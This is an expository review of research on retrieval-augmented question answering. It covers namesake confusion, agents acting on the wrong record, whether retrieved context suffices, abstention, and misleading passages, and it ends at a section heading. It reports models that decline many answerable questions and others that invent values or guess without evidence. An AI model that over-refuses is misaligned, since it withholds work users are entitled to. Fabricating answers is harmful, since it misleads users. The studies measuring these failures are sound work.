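In *Simple Entity-Centric Questions Challenge Dense Retrievers* (2021), Sciavolino, Zhong and colleagues built EntityQuestions, a set of questions based on Wikidata facts. They chose 24 relations, wrote a question template for each and filled it with up to 1,000 entities. A typical question is "Where was Arve Furset born?" Each answer appears in a sentence on Wikipedia, so a search for the name should find it.

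The embedding retriever that Karpukhin and colleagues trained on Natural Questions put an answer in its top 20 passages for 80.1% of those questions, but for only 49.7% of EntityQuestions. BM25, which matches keywords, scored 64.4% on Natural Questions and 72.0% on EntityQuestions. On questions about birthplaces, the embedding retriever scored 25.4% and BM25 75.3%. The embedding retriever did well on entities that Wikipedia links to often and poorly on rare ones, while BM25 was less sensitive to frequency. A keyword index only has to match the rare string "Furset", but an embedding network has to map the name to a distinctive vector, which is hard if the name rarely appeared in its training data.

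When Sciavolino and colleagues trained the retriever on other birthplace questions, whose names and answers shared no words with those in the test, its score rose from 25.4% to about 74%. Retraining only the passage network gave 72.8%, but retraining only the question network gave 45.4%. Passages that state birthplaces had originally received very similar vectors, so the retriever could hardly distinguish them even with a better question vector. However, the training lowered the score on Natural Questions from 80.1% to 62.8%.

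*When Not to Trust Language Models* (2022) introduced PopQA, a set of 14,000 questions about entities of varying popularity, measured by Wikipedia page views. GPT-3 answered only 19% of the 4,000 least popular questions correctly from memory, hardly more than much smaller models did. The paper also compared GPT-3's answers with and without the top passage from Contriever, an embedding retriever.

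| GPT-3's answer | Share of questions | Passage contained the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Right with and without the passage | 24% | 83% |
| Right only with the passage | 17% | 88% |
| Right only without the passage | 10% | 14% |
| Wrong both times | 49% | 11% |

These figures imply that the passage contained the answer for 42% of questions, and that on those questions it raised GPT-3's accuracy from about 51% to 84%. On the other questions, it lowered accuracy from about 22% to 10%, so GPT-3 got about half as many right as it would have from memory. Nearly 90% of GPT-3's errors with retrieval were on questions where the passage lacked the answer. That share would probably be lower in a system that gives the model 20 passages instead of one.

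Because retrieval mostly hurt answers about popular entities, the researchers tried retrieving only when an entity's page views were below a threshold. The best version scored 46.5%, 5.3 points more than the best version that treated all questions alike, and skipping retrieval for the other questions roughly halved the cost of using GPT-3. But this method relied on PopQA's record of which entity each question is about. A system that has only the name "Michael Jordan" might look up the basketball player's page views and skip retrieval on a question about the scientist, where it needs retrieval most.

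### Several entities with one name

*Evaluating Entity Disambiguation and the Role of Popularity in Retrieval-Based NLP* (Chen, Gudipati et al., 2021) tested retrieval for entities that share a name. Its AmbER sets group these entities and include questions about both the most popular one and the others. The wording of each question is meant to show which entity it is about. For example, "What musical instrument does Abe Lincoln play?" refers to a trombonist, but BLINK, a retriever based on entity linking, ranked the president's page first and the trombonist's sixth.

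The table shows results for questions about people. The last column gives the share of questions about less popular people where the retriever ranked a namesake's page above the correct one.

| Retriever | Right page first, most popular person | Right page first, less popular people | Namesake ranked higher |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF (keywords) | 28.2% | 7.3% | 76.1% |
| DPR (embeddings) | 19.6% | 7.9% | 27.0% |
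| BLINK (entity linker) | 40.5% | 24.6% | 27.6% |
| Bootleg (entity linker) | 77.1% | 59.1% | 28.7% |

Keyword search, which did well on obscure names, was the most likely to confuse namesakes. Matching the name doesn't help when every candidate has it. All four retrievers showed popularity bias, including TF-IDF, which isn't trained and so couldn't have learned which people are famous. Chen and colleagues suggest that popular people have longer pages, which may repeat the matching words more often.

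Explicit entity linking helped, but not reliably. Bootleg, an entity linker, got every question right in only 36% of the sets about people. For things other than people, such as films and songs, it ranked the right page first for 59.8% of questions but only 3.5% of true-or-false claims built from the same facts.

In an oracle experiment on the questions about films, songs and other things, the reader model received only the right page. Its F1 was 83.5, compared with 26.0 when it received 20 pages from the embedding retriever. The gap between popular and less popular entities shrank from 11 points to 3. Chen and colleagues conclude that the bias comes from the retriever, not the reader. However, because the reader received a single page, it never had to choose between namesakes.

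*AmbigDocs* (Lee, Ye and Choi, 2024) gave reader models passages about several entities with the same name. Its 36,098 questions, generated using Wikipedia's disambiguation pages, have about three valid answers each. One asks in which state Judge Day was born, and the passages describe three judges of that name, from Alabama, Ohio and Rhode Island. A complete answer gives all three states and matches each to the right judge. Since the model has all the passages it needs, any incomplete answer is a reading failure.

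With worked examples in the prompt, GPT-4 gave a complete answer to 58% of the questions and Mistral-7B to 43%. Without the examples, the rate was about 20 points lower for GPT-4 and 10 points lower for Mistral-7B. In other cases, models left out some of the people with the same name, gave one answer without saying whom it was about, or merged several people into one. Lee and colleagues consider merging the most harmful. Asked "Where was Michael Jordan educated?", a model might list North Carolina and San Diego as if one man had attended both.

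Not all of the incomplete answers are mistakes in ordinary use, because, as Lee and colleagues note, an answer about one person can be useful if nearly everyone who types the name means that person. Unlike the AmbER sets, AmbigDocs gives no clue to the intended entity in its questions, so it tests whether a model distinguishes entities that share a name rather than whether it picks the right one.

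The scores above come from older retrievers and models, so they aren't current error rates. Retrievers had already improved by the time of PopQA, where Contriever beat BM25 overall but did worse on the least popular entities. Reader models have improved too. On ShadowLink, GPT-5.4-mini usually chose the less famous namesake correctly when that entry was on its candidate list. Work from 2026 mostly tests systems in which nothing keeps the namesakes apart.

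### People with the same surname in company filings

*Beyond Similarity Search* (Amin, 2026) compares three ways of answering questions about 167,050 company filings to the US Securities and Exchange Commission. In the first, a language model writes an SQL query to a database of tables. The second uses embeddings to fetch the eight chunks of text closest to the question from the filings' risk sections. The third stores people, companies and filings in a graph. A model writes a query to find the relevant companies, and ordinary software then collects the records and text attached to their identifiers.

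All three used the same DeepSeek model. Amin asked 20 questions three times each and scored the answers by fixed rules, which also required a correct citation for most questions.

| Type of question | SQL, correct of 15 | Embeddings, correct of 15 | Graph, correct of 15 |
|---|---|---|---|
| What one company disclosed about a topic | 7 | 3 | 15 |
| Counts across all companies | 15 | 0 | 6 |
| The subsidiaries and risks of companies where a person is an insider | 0 | 0 | 14 |
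| Whether a subsidiary also files its own reports | 14 | 6 | 15 |

Six of the 180 answers contained confident falsehoods. All six came from the SQL system, on questions about a person's companies, and merged people with the same surname. The answer for Monica Lozano, a board member at several companies, included Mondelez and Ternium, which belong in the records of Mariano and Santiago Lozano. The SQL queries had matched on the name, so the reader received a table that already mixed the three people.

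Amin chose most of these people because they shared a surname with someone else in the data, so the six errors are weak evidence of how common such mistakes are. The surnames also had to be absent from every risk section, so the embedding system could not find the people.

Amin is only partly right that the graph's structure prevents this error because the identifier is set before the model reads any text. The model still has to find the person by name when it writes the first query, and a wrong choice there would carry through to the answer. In this example, comparing full names would also have separated Monica from Mariano and Santiago. Identifiers are essential when two people have the same full name, and more generally they prevent later steps from adding someone else's records.

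A better description of the database led the SQL system to give more false answers. The system had often declined to answer the questions about people, but it began answering them after Amin added a sentence explaining how the database stores names.

The embedding system made a different kind of entity error. When asked about the supply-chain risks Moderna had disclosed, it retrieved supply-chain passages from Entegris, NVIDIA and other companies. It had succeeded on the same question when the collection held only one month of filings. The larger collection, with more than 500,000 chunks, contained enough supply-chain passages from other companies to fill the top eight results.

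Amin counts the other 12 answers in this category as correct but uncited. To get that label, an answer needed little more than the company's name and a word related to the topic, and it could take both from the question. Some of those answers may therefore have contained nothing that Moderna or the other companies had disclosed. A stronger retriever might do better, because the embedding model was small and many chunks were too long for it to process in full.

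### Actions on the wrong record

An agent that can send email or edit files may act on the wrong entity before anyone sees an answer. In *Entity Binding Failures in Tool-Augmented Agents*, Suresh Babu and Indukuri (2026) gave five models 60 simulated office tasks, such as emailing "Alex" about a product launch when the contacts include more than one Alex. The models always chose the right tool, but when they had to act immediately, they used it on the wrong person, event or document in 24% to 26% of runs, depending on how the system presented the tools and records.

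Those averages hide large differences between kinds of task. For the simplest method, the percentages imply 78 wrong actions in 300 runs:

- 40 came from eight calendar tasks in which the right event depended on timing. Every model failed every one of them, typically by rescheduling an internal meeting about the launch instead of the launch event.
- 25 came from five tasks with no single right target. The only safe response was to ask, which this method didn't allow, so the failures were built into the test.
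- 13 came from 13 tasks in which names collided or the same name appeared in several systems.

Shared names thus caused at most a sixth of the wrong actions. The calendar result also calls for some caution, because if five models all reject the labelled answer in all eight tasks, the instructions may not make that answer clear.

Suresh Babu and Indukuri also tested a gate that lets the agent act only when one candidate is clearly best. If $s_1$ and $s_2$ are the scores of the top two candidates, the rule is

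$$s_1>\tau\quad\text{and}\quad s_1-s_2>\delta$$

where $\tau$ is a minimum score and $\delta$ a minimum lead. In the earlier example with invented scores, the basketball player had 0.88 and the scientist 0.82. With $\delta=0.1$, the agent would stop and ask which man the user meant instead of choosing the wrong one. In the experiment, prompts told the models to compare the candidates in this spirit, and no separate program calculated the scores.

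The gate eliminated wrong-entity actions, but the share of tasks completed fell from 74.0% to 31.7%. A stricter version, which also required evidence for each choice, completed 26.0%. The first gate blocked action in 68.3% of runs, although only 8.3% of the tasks had no single right target. Compared with acting immediately, it prevented 78 wrong actions but also blocked 127 correct ones. The paper reports no unnecessary clarification, but that measure covers only tasks with a single plausible candidate. A user could still complete the blocked tasks by answering a question, which is more worthwhile before deleting a document than before opening one, because deleting the wrong document is much worse.

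### Finding the right entity but not the fact

Errors in identifying an entity are easier to separate from other errors when a test scores the entity separately. *DRBENCHER* does this with questions that describe an entity without naming it, then ask for a calculation about it. The model has to name the entity on one line and give a number on another. In one question, the clues describe the Zugspitze, a mountain whose elevation the model needs for a calculation about a pendulum.

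On the 268 human-approved questions, Claude Opus 4.6 named the right entity 86% of the time but gave the right number only 20% of the time. GPT-5.2 named the right entity 82% of the time and gave the right number about 10% of the time. If Opus were as accurate on the entities it missed as on those it found, identifying every entity correctly would raise its accuracy only from 20% to about 23%. Wrong values for properties such as elevation or revenue accounted for 64% of Opus's failures, and wrong entities accounted for 14%. For a smaller Qwen model, wrong entities accounted for 40% of failures.

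The paper describes those failures as errors in retrieving properties, but the evaluation prompt and settings list no search tools, and the researchers trace the values to the models' memories. The result therefore shows that models are much better at identifying an entity from memory than at recalling exact figures about it. It doesn't measure how well an agent would look the figures up. The test may also miss some confusions between namesakes, because it checks the entity by matching its name. For example, one question is about Los Ángeles in Chile, and a model that confused it with the Californian city might still get credit for the entity.

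With search, an agent can still attach a fact to the wrong entity, as happened in 11.3% of the failures in SearchAuditBench.

### Adding identifiers and searching by entity

The easiest remedy is to label each passage with the entity it is about. Karpukhin and colleagues did this by putting the article's title at the front of each passage. For company filings, a developer could store the SEC's company number with each chunk and search only the chunks with the right number. Amin expects this filter to fix the Moderna error but didn't test it.

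With a filter, the system still has to choose the right company, but it does so before the search. The filter can fail if the database applies it too late. During development, Amin's database picked the nearest chunks before filtering them, so one search returned nothing although 164 chunks matched the filter. Amin objects that metadata in the embedded text has to be re-embedded whenever it changes, but a company's number rarely changes, and a filter doesn't require new embeddings.

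A system can also skip the similarity search and fetch documents by the entities named in the question. Shavarani and Sarkar (2024), in *Entity Retrieval for Answering Entity-Centric Questions*, report that this method was more accurate and more efficient than keyword or embedding retrieval. It should work best for obscure names that refer to only one entity. If people share a name, choosing the wrong one would fill the prompt with pages about that person.

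In Amin's comparison, graph retrieval got 50 of 60 answers right, SQL got 36, and embeddings got nine. Graph retrieval used about 521,000 tokens and SQL about 144,000, or 2.6 times as many per correct answer for the graph. On the counting questions, it used 12 times as many tokens as SQL and got fewer than half as many right. The model also needed a second attempt at writing the query more often with the graph, although the paper gives the number as 19 of 60 in one place and 34 in another.

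The graph also depended on identifiers that the SEC had already assigned to people and companies. The lists of subsidiaries that companies file don't include these identifiers, so Amin matched subsidiaries by name, which linked only 246 of about 200,000 to a company with its own filings. Most of the rest may have no filings to match. Still, a developer working with emails or internal documents would have to match every person and organisation this way. Amin both built the graph and wrote the test questions, so the graph's lead may be different on other people's questions.

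### Asking which entity the user means

When a question doesn't make clear which entity it refers to, the system can ask the user. In the earlier test on requests about tables, asking for clarification raised success considerably, but the system asked many unnecessary questions. *A Small Model Asks Better* (He, Popa and Danilevsky, 2026) studied the problem of unnecessary questions using conversations about finance, government, technical documentation and Wikipedia topics.

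The ClariEdge dataset includes questions that become ambiguous only once the retrieved text is considered. For example, a user asks whether "the language" descended from Common Brittonic is still spoken, and the passages mention three such languages, Welsh, Breton and Cornish. The dataset also includes questions that only look ambiguous. "When are the services of this division available?" is clear if the user has just said they work in the Northeast division.

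The table shows how often each model made the right decision on the 383 test conversations.

| Model | Ambiguous: asked | Plainly clear: didn't ask | Clear from context: didn't ask |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 48.1% | 90.5% | 92.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 93.3% | 72.5% | 48.1% |
| Granite 4.1, 3 billion parameters | 26.9% | 88.0% | 55.7% |
| The same Granite model after training | 91.3% | 99.5% | 96.2% |

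GPT-5.6 Sol asked for clarification on nearly all the ambiguous questions, but also on more than a quarter of the plainly clear ones. That would be tiresome in practice, where most questions are probably clear. If 50 of 1,000 questions were ambiguous and the rest plainly clear, GPT-5.6 Sol would ask 47 useful clarifying questions and about 260 useless ones, while the trained Granite model would ask 46 useful ones and about five useless ones.

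When the retrieved text contained the possible meanings, the trained model also listed more of the correct options than GPT-5.6 Sol did (91% versus 64%). A user whose meaning is missing from the list may pick a wrong option or have to explain again.

Training took only about 3,500 examples and a small model, but people had to check the examples. The test may also overstate how well the trained model does. He and colleagues built the deceptively clear questions by having a language model write questions that were supposed to be ambiguous, then keeping those that people judged clear. This selects questions that language models tend to get wrong. When two annotators relabelled 20 of these questions, they disagreed on four, so the trained model may partly have learned the original annotators' habits. Granite 4.0 Micro, a related model with the same training, still outperformed untrained models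 on conversations about banks and telecommunications companies, which weren't in the training data.

The study measures the decision to ask and the options offered, but not whether the final answers improved. A check after retrieval can detect ambiguity only if the passages reveal it. If a user asks where Michael Jordan studied and every retrieved passage is about the basketball player, nothing in those passages indicates that the system should ask which Michael Jordan the user means.

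## What models do when the evidence is missing

A passage can be about the right person or thing and still lack the answer. *Deeper insights into retrieval augmented generation* (Rashtchian and Juan, 2025) gives the example of a question asking which famous laboratory contained the room 404 that gave the web error "404 Page Not Found" its number. A passage that places the room at CERN answers the question, but one that only explains that the server can't find the page is on topic without being helpful. A model that receives only the second passage can abstain, answer from parametric knowledge or guess.

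To find out how often models do each of these, *Sufficient Context* (Joren, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) sorts questions by whether the retrieved text is enough to answer them.

### Deciding whether the evidence is enough

The paper defines retrieved text $C$ as sufficient context for a question $Q$ if and only if some answer $A'$ is plausible given the information in $C$. A plausible answer to a question about a birthplace, for example, must be a place. The definition doesn't depend on the correct answer, so a developer can apply it to live questions, which have no answer key. Text can therefore be sufficient and wrong. For example, an old page that names a company's former chief executive as the current one is sufficient context for the question of who runs the company.

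The reader may combine facts but not invent the links between them. If the text says only that Bob's mother was born in New York, the reader can't tell where Bob was born. The reader can tell if the text adds that his mother is Alice and that all of Alice's children were born in New York.

Joren and colleagues also set rules for ambiguous names. For the question "What sport does Mia play?", a text in which Mia from New York plays basketball and Mia from California plays volleyball is sufficient context, because a reader can answer for either Mia. For the question of which country Ali lives in, "Ali lives in Paris" is insufficient, because there is also a Paris in Texas. Adding a sentence about Ali taking the train from Paris to Marseille makes the context sufficient.

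Under this definition, text about the wrong person can count as sufficient. If a user asks where Michael Jordan studied and means the scientist, pages about the basketball player would count. Testing for sufficiency therefore can't replace checking that the text is about the right entity.

To label thousands of cases, the researchers built an automatic rater. A language model receives the question and the text, lists the smaller questions it would need to answer, answers them and gives a yes-or-no verdict. Gemini 1.5 Pro, with one worked example in the prompt, agreed with human labels on 93% of 115 cases. Agreement was 87% without the example, and 81% for a method that only checked whether the known answer appeared in the text. With so few cases, the rater's true accuracy could be from about 87% to 96%.

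The rater's accuracy is probably lower when the insufficient text is almost sufficient. Chen, Hua and Xiao (2026), in *Relevance Is Not Sufficient Evidence*, ran the same prompt on OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna with matched pairs of cases, one with sufficient text and one without. In some pairs, the only difference was that a related passage replaced one that the answer needed. The rater labelled 78.4% of cases correctly, averaged over the pairs, where chance is 50%.

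### How 2024 models answered

Joren and colleagues had a language model judge each response as correct, abstained or wrong. They call the wrong answers hallucinations, although some come from misreading good evidence. Their questions came from HotpotQA, MuSiQue (questions that combine two to four facts) and FreshQA (questions about current facts, with web pages chosen by people as sources). The rater judged the context sufficient for 44% of the HotpotQA questions, 45% of the MuSiQue questions and 77% of the FreshQA questions.

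Models abstained less often when they were given retrieved text. The abstention rate fell from 84.1% to 52% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 100% to 18.6% for Gemini 1.5 Pro, but only from 34.4% to 31.2% for GPT-4o. Joren and colleagues suggest that having any text makes models more confident, so they give wrong answers when they should abstain.

However, these rates include questions that the text does answer, where abstaining less is an improvement. Gemini's 100% comes from FreshQA, where a model that abstained only when the text was insufficient would abstain on 23% of questions. The 18.6% is close to that if it comes from the same set. The source of the Claude figures is less clear. The paper's accuracy table implies that Claude answered more than half of the questions correctly on every set, in which case it could not have abstained on 52% of them.

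The paper gives complete breakdowns for two smaller models, and they don't support the idea that retrieval mainly turns abstentions into wrong answers. On MuSiQue, retrieval lowered Llama 3.1 8B's abstention rate from 76.4% to 53.6%, while correct answers rose by 16.8 points and wrong answers by 6.0. On HotpotQA, Llama's wrong answers fell slightly, and Mistral 7B's fell on both datasets.

Rashtchian and Juan report a much larger effect for Google's Gemma, which answered 10.2% of questions wrongly with no text and 66.1% with insufficient text. But the second figure covers only questions for which retrieval had failed, and those may be harder.

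The results for the 115 cases that people labelled avoid some of these problems. Sixty-three had sufficient context and 52 didn't.

| Model | Sufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Insufficient: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Wrong answers that lacked evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | 84% | 2% | 14% | 10% | 50% | 40% | 21 of 30 |
| GPT-4o | 83% | 5% | 13% | 23% | 62% | 15% | 8 of 16 |
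| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 86% | 11% | 3% | 10% | 54% | 37% | 19 of 21 |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | 78% | 5% | 18% | 8% | 73% | 19% | 10 of 21 |
| Gemma 2 27B | 71% | 3% | 25% | 10% | 56% | 35% | 18 of 34 |

Every model abstained far more often when the evidence was missing, so these models could often detect its absence. They still gave a wrong answer in 15% to 40% of the cases where evidence was missing.

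### Whether better retrieval would be enough

Joren and colleagues conclude that better retrieval alone can't solve the problem, because models also make mistakes with sufficient context. The table supports this. Even with sufficient text for every question, the best of these models would presumably fail to give a correct answer to about 14%. Not all of those failures would be misreadings. In some cases the retrieved text gave a different answer from the reference, and often the researchers couldn't tell what had gone wrong.

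The conclusion leaves open which stage causes more errors. Missing evidence accounted for 90% of Claude's wrong answers but only half of GPT-4o's, although both models read the same text. If the models, once given the evidence, did as well on the 52 questions that lacked it as they did on the rest, perfect retrieval would raise Claude's accuracy from 51% to 86% and Gemma's from 43% to 71%. It would remove 49% to 71% of failures, depending on the model, if abstentions count as failures. Retrieval was therefore the larger problem for most of these models, at least on this small set of deliberately difficult questions.

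### Correct answers without enough evidence

On the three larger question sets, the leading models answered roughly 35% to 62% of questions correctly when the rater judged the context insufficient. This accuracy without evidence is $b$ in the earlier formula. Joren and colleagues read such answers and found several explanations.

Some answers are easy to guess, such as which of two bands has more members. For other questions, the text supplies one fact and the rest comes from the model's training. For example, one question asks which role an actress from the film *Claudine's Return* played in *Married... with Children*. The text lists the actresses but not their roles in the series. A model can also infer an answer that the rater thought too remote from the text, for instance by cross-referencing lists of cycling races and winners, or guess which reading of an ambiguous question the annotator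 intended. It may also have learned the whole answer in training, or the rater or the judge may have made a mistake.

The researchers didn't count these cases. They believe knowledge from training explains most of them, but also report that many correct answers remain after removing the questions a model could answer without any text. Rater errors probably explain only a small part. In the human-labelled cases, about 8% of the contexts that the rater called insufficient were sufficient, which would add around six percentage points to apparent accuracy.

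How often a model answers correctly without evidence depends heavily on the type of question. GPT-4o could answer 48% of the HotpotQA questions with no retrieved text. In the human-labelled cases, which come partly from sets about obscure entities, only 8% to 23% of answers were correct without sufficient evidence. *Rethinking Agentic RAG* (2026) removed the supporting passages from the collection for 400 questions per set. A search agent that combined keywords and embeddings still answered 18% of the HotpotQA questions correctly and declined to answer 66%. On 2WikiMultiHopQA, it answered only 4% correctly and declined 91%.

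When that agent used explicit keyword conditions instead, its average refusal rate over three question sets rose from 77% to 83%, and wrong answers fell from 13% to 8%. A keyword search that finds nothing is a fairly clear sign that the evidence is absent, while an embedding search always returns something related.

### Deciding when to answer

A system could abstain whenever the rater finds the context insufficient, but it would then lose all the correct answers just described. Joren and colleagues instead combined the rater's verdict with the model's own confidence. They used logistic regression to estimate the chance of a wrong answer, which has the form

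$$P(\text{wrong})=\sigma(w_0+w_1c+w_2s)$$

Here $c$ is the model's confidence, $s$ is 1 if the context is sufficient and 0 if not, and $\sigma$ converts the sum to a probability. The weights come from examples with known answers. The system answers only if the estimated risk is below a threshold the developer chooses.

For proprietary models, the researchers measured confidence by asking for the two most likely answers and a probability for each. For open models, they sampled 20 answers to each question and repeatedly asked the model whether they were right. A cheaper rater with 24 billion parameters split the context into chunks of 1,600 tokens and judged whether each contained enough information to answer the question. It accepted the context if any one chunk was enough, so it could wrongly reject context when the answer needed facts from two chunks.

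A stricter threshold raises accuracy on the questions answered but also withholds some correct answers. Suppose a model gets 60 of 100 questions right. If the system withholds 30 answers, eight of them correct, accuracy rises from 60% on all 100 questions to 74% on the remaining 70, but the user receives 52 correct answers instead of 60.

Adding the rater raised accuracy among answered questions by 2% to 10% compared with using confidence alone. The gain exceeded 10% for Gemma on HotpotQA when the system answered only the safest questions. For Gemini 1.5 Pro, it exceeded 5% when the system answered about 70% of questions. On MuSiQue, where Gemma was right only 18% of the time, the rater's verdict added nothing because the regression gave it a weight of zero.

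When a model can't know the answer from training, its confidence is a poor guide to whether the evidence is sufficient. Chen and colleagues tested four methods that depend on a generated answer, using a model with 1.5 billion parameters and questions about invented news. None did noticeably better than chance at telling sufficient evidence from insufficient. The researchers also built RINSE, a scorer that examines only the question and the passages. Used as a filter before 12 small reader models, it reduced the share of questions they answered from 64% to 51% when the evidence was insufficient, and from 86% to 78% when it was sufficient.

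A system can also search again when the context is insufficient. Google Research's *Unlocking dependable responses with Gemini Enterprise Agent Platform’s Agentic RAG* describes a product that does this.

### Training models to abstain

Joren and colleagues also tried to teach models directly to abstain. They trained Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B on 2,000 examples from each of two question sets. One version of the training data kept all the reference answers. In the other two, they changed 400 answers to "I don't know", choosing them either at random or from cases with insufficient context. The table shows the results on MuSiQue with retrieved text.

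| Training | Llama: correct | Abstained | Wrong | Mistral: correct | Abstained | Wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.6% | 53.6% | 26.8% | 28.8% | 11.8% | 59.4% |
| Reference answers only | 29.2% | 31.4% | 39.4% | 31.4% | 0% | 68.6% |
| "I don't know", random cases | 26.8% | 37.2% | 36.0% | 23.0% | 1.2% | 75.8% |
| "I don't know", insufficient cases | 25.0% | 38.8% | 36.2% | 23.0% | 2.2% | 74.8% |

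Training that included "I don't know" examples produced more abstentions than training on reference answers alone. But every trained version abstained less and gave more wrong answers than the untrained model, and this was also true on HotpotQA.

The training data may explain why the models guessed when evidence was missing. About 56% of the HotpotQA examples had insufficient context, but only 20% had "I don't know" as the answer. At least 36% of the examples therefore taught the model to answer without enough evidence. The researchers also kept whichever saved version of each model gave the most correct answers, which favours guessing over abstaining.

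### Abstention in newer models

A single search makes most newer models more likely to abstain on questions they can't answer, but further searches make them less likely to do so. The best evidence comes from *DeclineCraft* (Thakur, Saparov and Ribeiro, 2026), which tested 27 models on questions about the video game *Minecraft*. The search collection held the game's wiki as of 31 March 2025. It contained the answers to 700 questions, and another 300 asked about features that the wiki covered only later.

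One of the 300 questions asks how many armor points copper horse armor provides. The answer is four, but the retrieved pages list only leather, iron, gold and diamond armor. Gemma 4 31B replied that the text didn't contain the answer, which counts as a correct abstention. Llama 3.3 70B, without retrieval, made up a value of eight. Qwen3 32B stated that the item doesn't exist and so provides no points. Thakur and colleagues don't count such denials as abstentions, because an old wiki can't show that something doesn't exist now.

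The system that Leung and colleagues studied made the same kind of mistake. When asked how much a company had raised in December 2018, it answered that the company had raised nothing, although the documents didn't mention fundraising that month. Leung and colleagues counted few abstention failures, but that count is probably too low, because their examples of three other error types also involve questions the system should have declined to answer.

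The table shows how often models abstained on the 300 unanswerable questions. The models listed by name ran at their default settings or with extended reasoning switched off.

| Model | No retrieval | One search | Up to three searches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B | 6.0% | 83.3% | 76.0% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 3.7% | 71.3% | 66.7% |
| GPT-5 mini | 43.0% | 70.3% | 52.7% |
| GPT-OSS 120B | 2.0% | 60.3% | 45.0% |
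| Qwen3.5 27B | 2.3% | 36.0% | 19.7% |
| Qwen3-Next 80B | 8.7% | 13.0% | 6.0% |
| Average of all 40 configurations | 17.1% | 56.4% | 46.4% |

Part of the increase after one search comes from excluding denials, which were most common without retrieval. If denials counted as abstentions, the averages would be about 50%, 70% and 64%, so the pattern would be weaker but still there.

The extra searches raised average accuracy on the answerable questions only from 68.5% to 69.3%. They can also retrieve related material that the model uses to produce a wrong answer. After one search, GPT-OSS 120B correctly abstained on a question about a creature called the Sulfur Cube, but after searching further, it answered from a passage about Magma Cubes. Retrieving ten passages at once instead of five also lowered abstention, from 56.8% to 51.7% across 11 models, so the amount of text may matter as well as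 the repeated searching.

Neither larger nor more recent models abstained more reliably. Models trained specifically to abstain did so more often, but they also abstained on many answerable questions. One of them, the 3-billion-parameter Trust-Align, correctly abstained on 89.3% of the unanswerable questions, compared with 35.7% for its base model, but attempted only 43.6% of the answerable ones.

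Xie, Gopinath and colleagues (2026), in *Over-Searching in Search-Augmented Large Language Models*, report that search lowered average abstention from 54.7% to 47.7% on questions with no definite answer. These questions ask about the future, assume something false or omit a necessary detail. In "What is the capital of Georgia?", for instance, "Georgia" could mean the country or the US state. One small model, Hermes3-3B, accounts for well over half of the drop. The other eight went from 52.7% to 50.2% on average, so search made little difference to most of them. Models abstained more often when the search results included text indicating that the question had no answer.

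Retrieved text can also make a model abstain too much. In *MuninAI* (2026), adding five retrieved abstracts raised abstention from 22.6% to 74.9% for Qwen3.6 and from 4.0% to 49.8% for Qwen3.8. Both models scored 18 to 21 points lower than without retrieval. When the search missed the right document, they treated the abstracts as conclusive and abstained instead of answering from their parametric knowledge.

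Telling a model to abstain doesn't remove this tradeoff. Chen and colleagues tested 12 readers with at most 32 billion parameters and instructed them to reply "unanswerable" if the documents lacked the answer. The readers still answered 40.0% to 99.3% of the questions with insufficient evidence and declined up to 29.7% of those with sufficient evidence.

*RefusalBench* (Muhamed, Ribeiro and colleagues, 2025) found a similar problem in larger models. Given a single document, GPT-4o answered only 4.3% of the questions it should have declined, but it also declined more than 60% of those it should have answered. The best model with one document, Claude 4 Sonnet, declined for the right reason 73.0% of the time. With several documents, the best was DeepSeek-R1, at 47.4%. These two scores exclude refusals that gave the wrong reason, so the models declined more often than the scores suggest.

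None of these abstention tests includes the strongest models of late 2026, and they mostly cover text that lacks the answer. *When the Knowledge Runs Out* (2026) reports that in Setiawan's study of small models, an explicit instruction to abstain worked well when the text lacked the answer but not when it was misleading.

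## What models do when the retrieved text misleads them

Retrieved text can lack the answer or, worse, point to a wrong one. Researchers measure the harm by adding a passage to the prompt and comparing the model's answers with and without it. They use three kinds of passage. If the question is where the scientist Michael Jordan earned his doctorate, an unrelated passage might be about coral reefs. A distractor might correctly state that the basketball player Michael Jordan earned his degree at North Carolina. A false passage might state that the scientist earned his doctorate at Berkeley.

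### True passages about the wrong year, place or person

*MISLEADQA* (Wang, Chu and colleagues, 2026) compares distractors with false passages on the same 959 multiple-choice questions. A question might ask for California's minimum wage on 1 January 2015, which the gold passage correctly gives as $9.00. The distractor gives the figure for 1 January 2016, $10.00, along with its date. The false passage gives $10.00 as the figure for 2015. Both misleading passages support the same wrong answer, but the distractor is true. Other distractors are about a different place, or about another entity with the same name. Each question has five options, including "Insufficient information".

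The researchers tested six open-weight models with 8 to 32 billion parameters, none of which reasoned before answering. For each model, they counted only the questions it had answered correctly without a passage. The table shows averages over the six models.

| Text supplied | Right answer | Planted wrong answer |
|---|---|---|
| Distractor only | 57% | 29% |
| False passage only | 18% | 75% |
| Distractor and gold passage | 99% | 1% |
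| False passage and gold passage | 77% | 21% |

The gold passage removed nearly all the harm from distractors, probably because a model can accept both passages and use the one with the right date. A model can't accept both the gold passage and a false one that contradicts it, and its choice between them depended heavily on their order. Models chose the planted answer 38% of the time when the false passage came first and 4% of the time when the gold passage did. Both passages came after the question, so the first passage was also the nearest to the question, and models may have favoured it for either reason.

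If the prompt contains only a distractor, an error counts as a retrieval failure. But these models had answered the same questions correctly without retrieval, so retrieval made their answers worse. An error is a reading failure if the prompt contains both the false passage and the gold passage.

The averages combine very different results across models and question sets. When given only a distractor, OLMo 2 chose the planted answer 73% of the time, while the other five models did so 16% to 26% of the time. The rate also ranged from 8% on one set of questions about places to 74% on questions about entities that share a name. Shared names may be especially misleading, but those questions also came from a different source, so their wording could explain part of the gap.

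Some of the models' original answers were probably lucky guesses, which are easier to overturn than knowledge. From a sample of 200 questions, Wang and colleagues kept only those that a model answered correctly with the options in three different orders. The rate at which models gave the planted answer then fell from 28% to 18% with distractors and from 71% to 58% with false passages.

Models often failed to notice that a distractor didn't apply to the question. When the researchers asked them directly, they recognised the mismatch for 62% of the distractors, although each distractor stated its year, place or entity. Even when a model had recognised the mismatch, it chose the planted answer on 20% of the questions it had originally got right. The model judged the distractor and answered the question in separate requests, so it may not have checked for the mismatch while answering.

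Wang and colleagues also tried telling models to answer only from passages that apply to the question, and to abstain if the passages conflict or none applies. When the only passage was a distractor, planted answers fell from 29% to 15%, but right answers fell from 57% to 7% because the models abstained on 78% of the questions. With only the gold passage, accuracy fell from 98.7% to 91.3%. The instruction did little when the only passage was false, since it told models not to correct the text from memory.

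### Why better retrievers can return worse distractors

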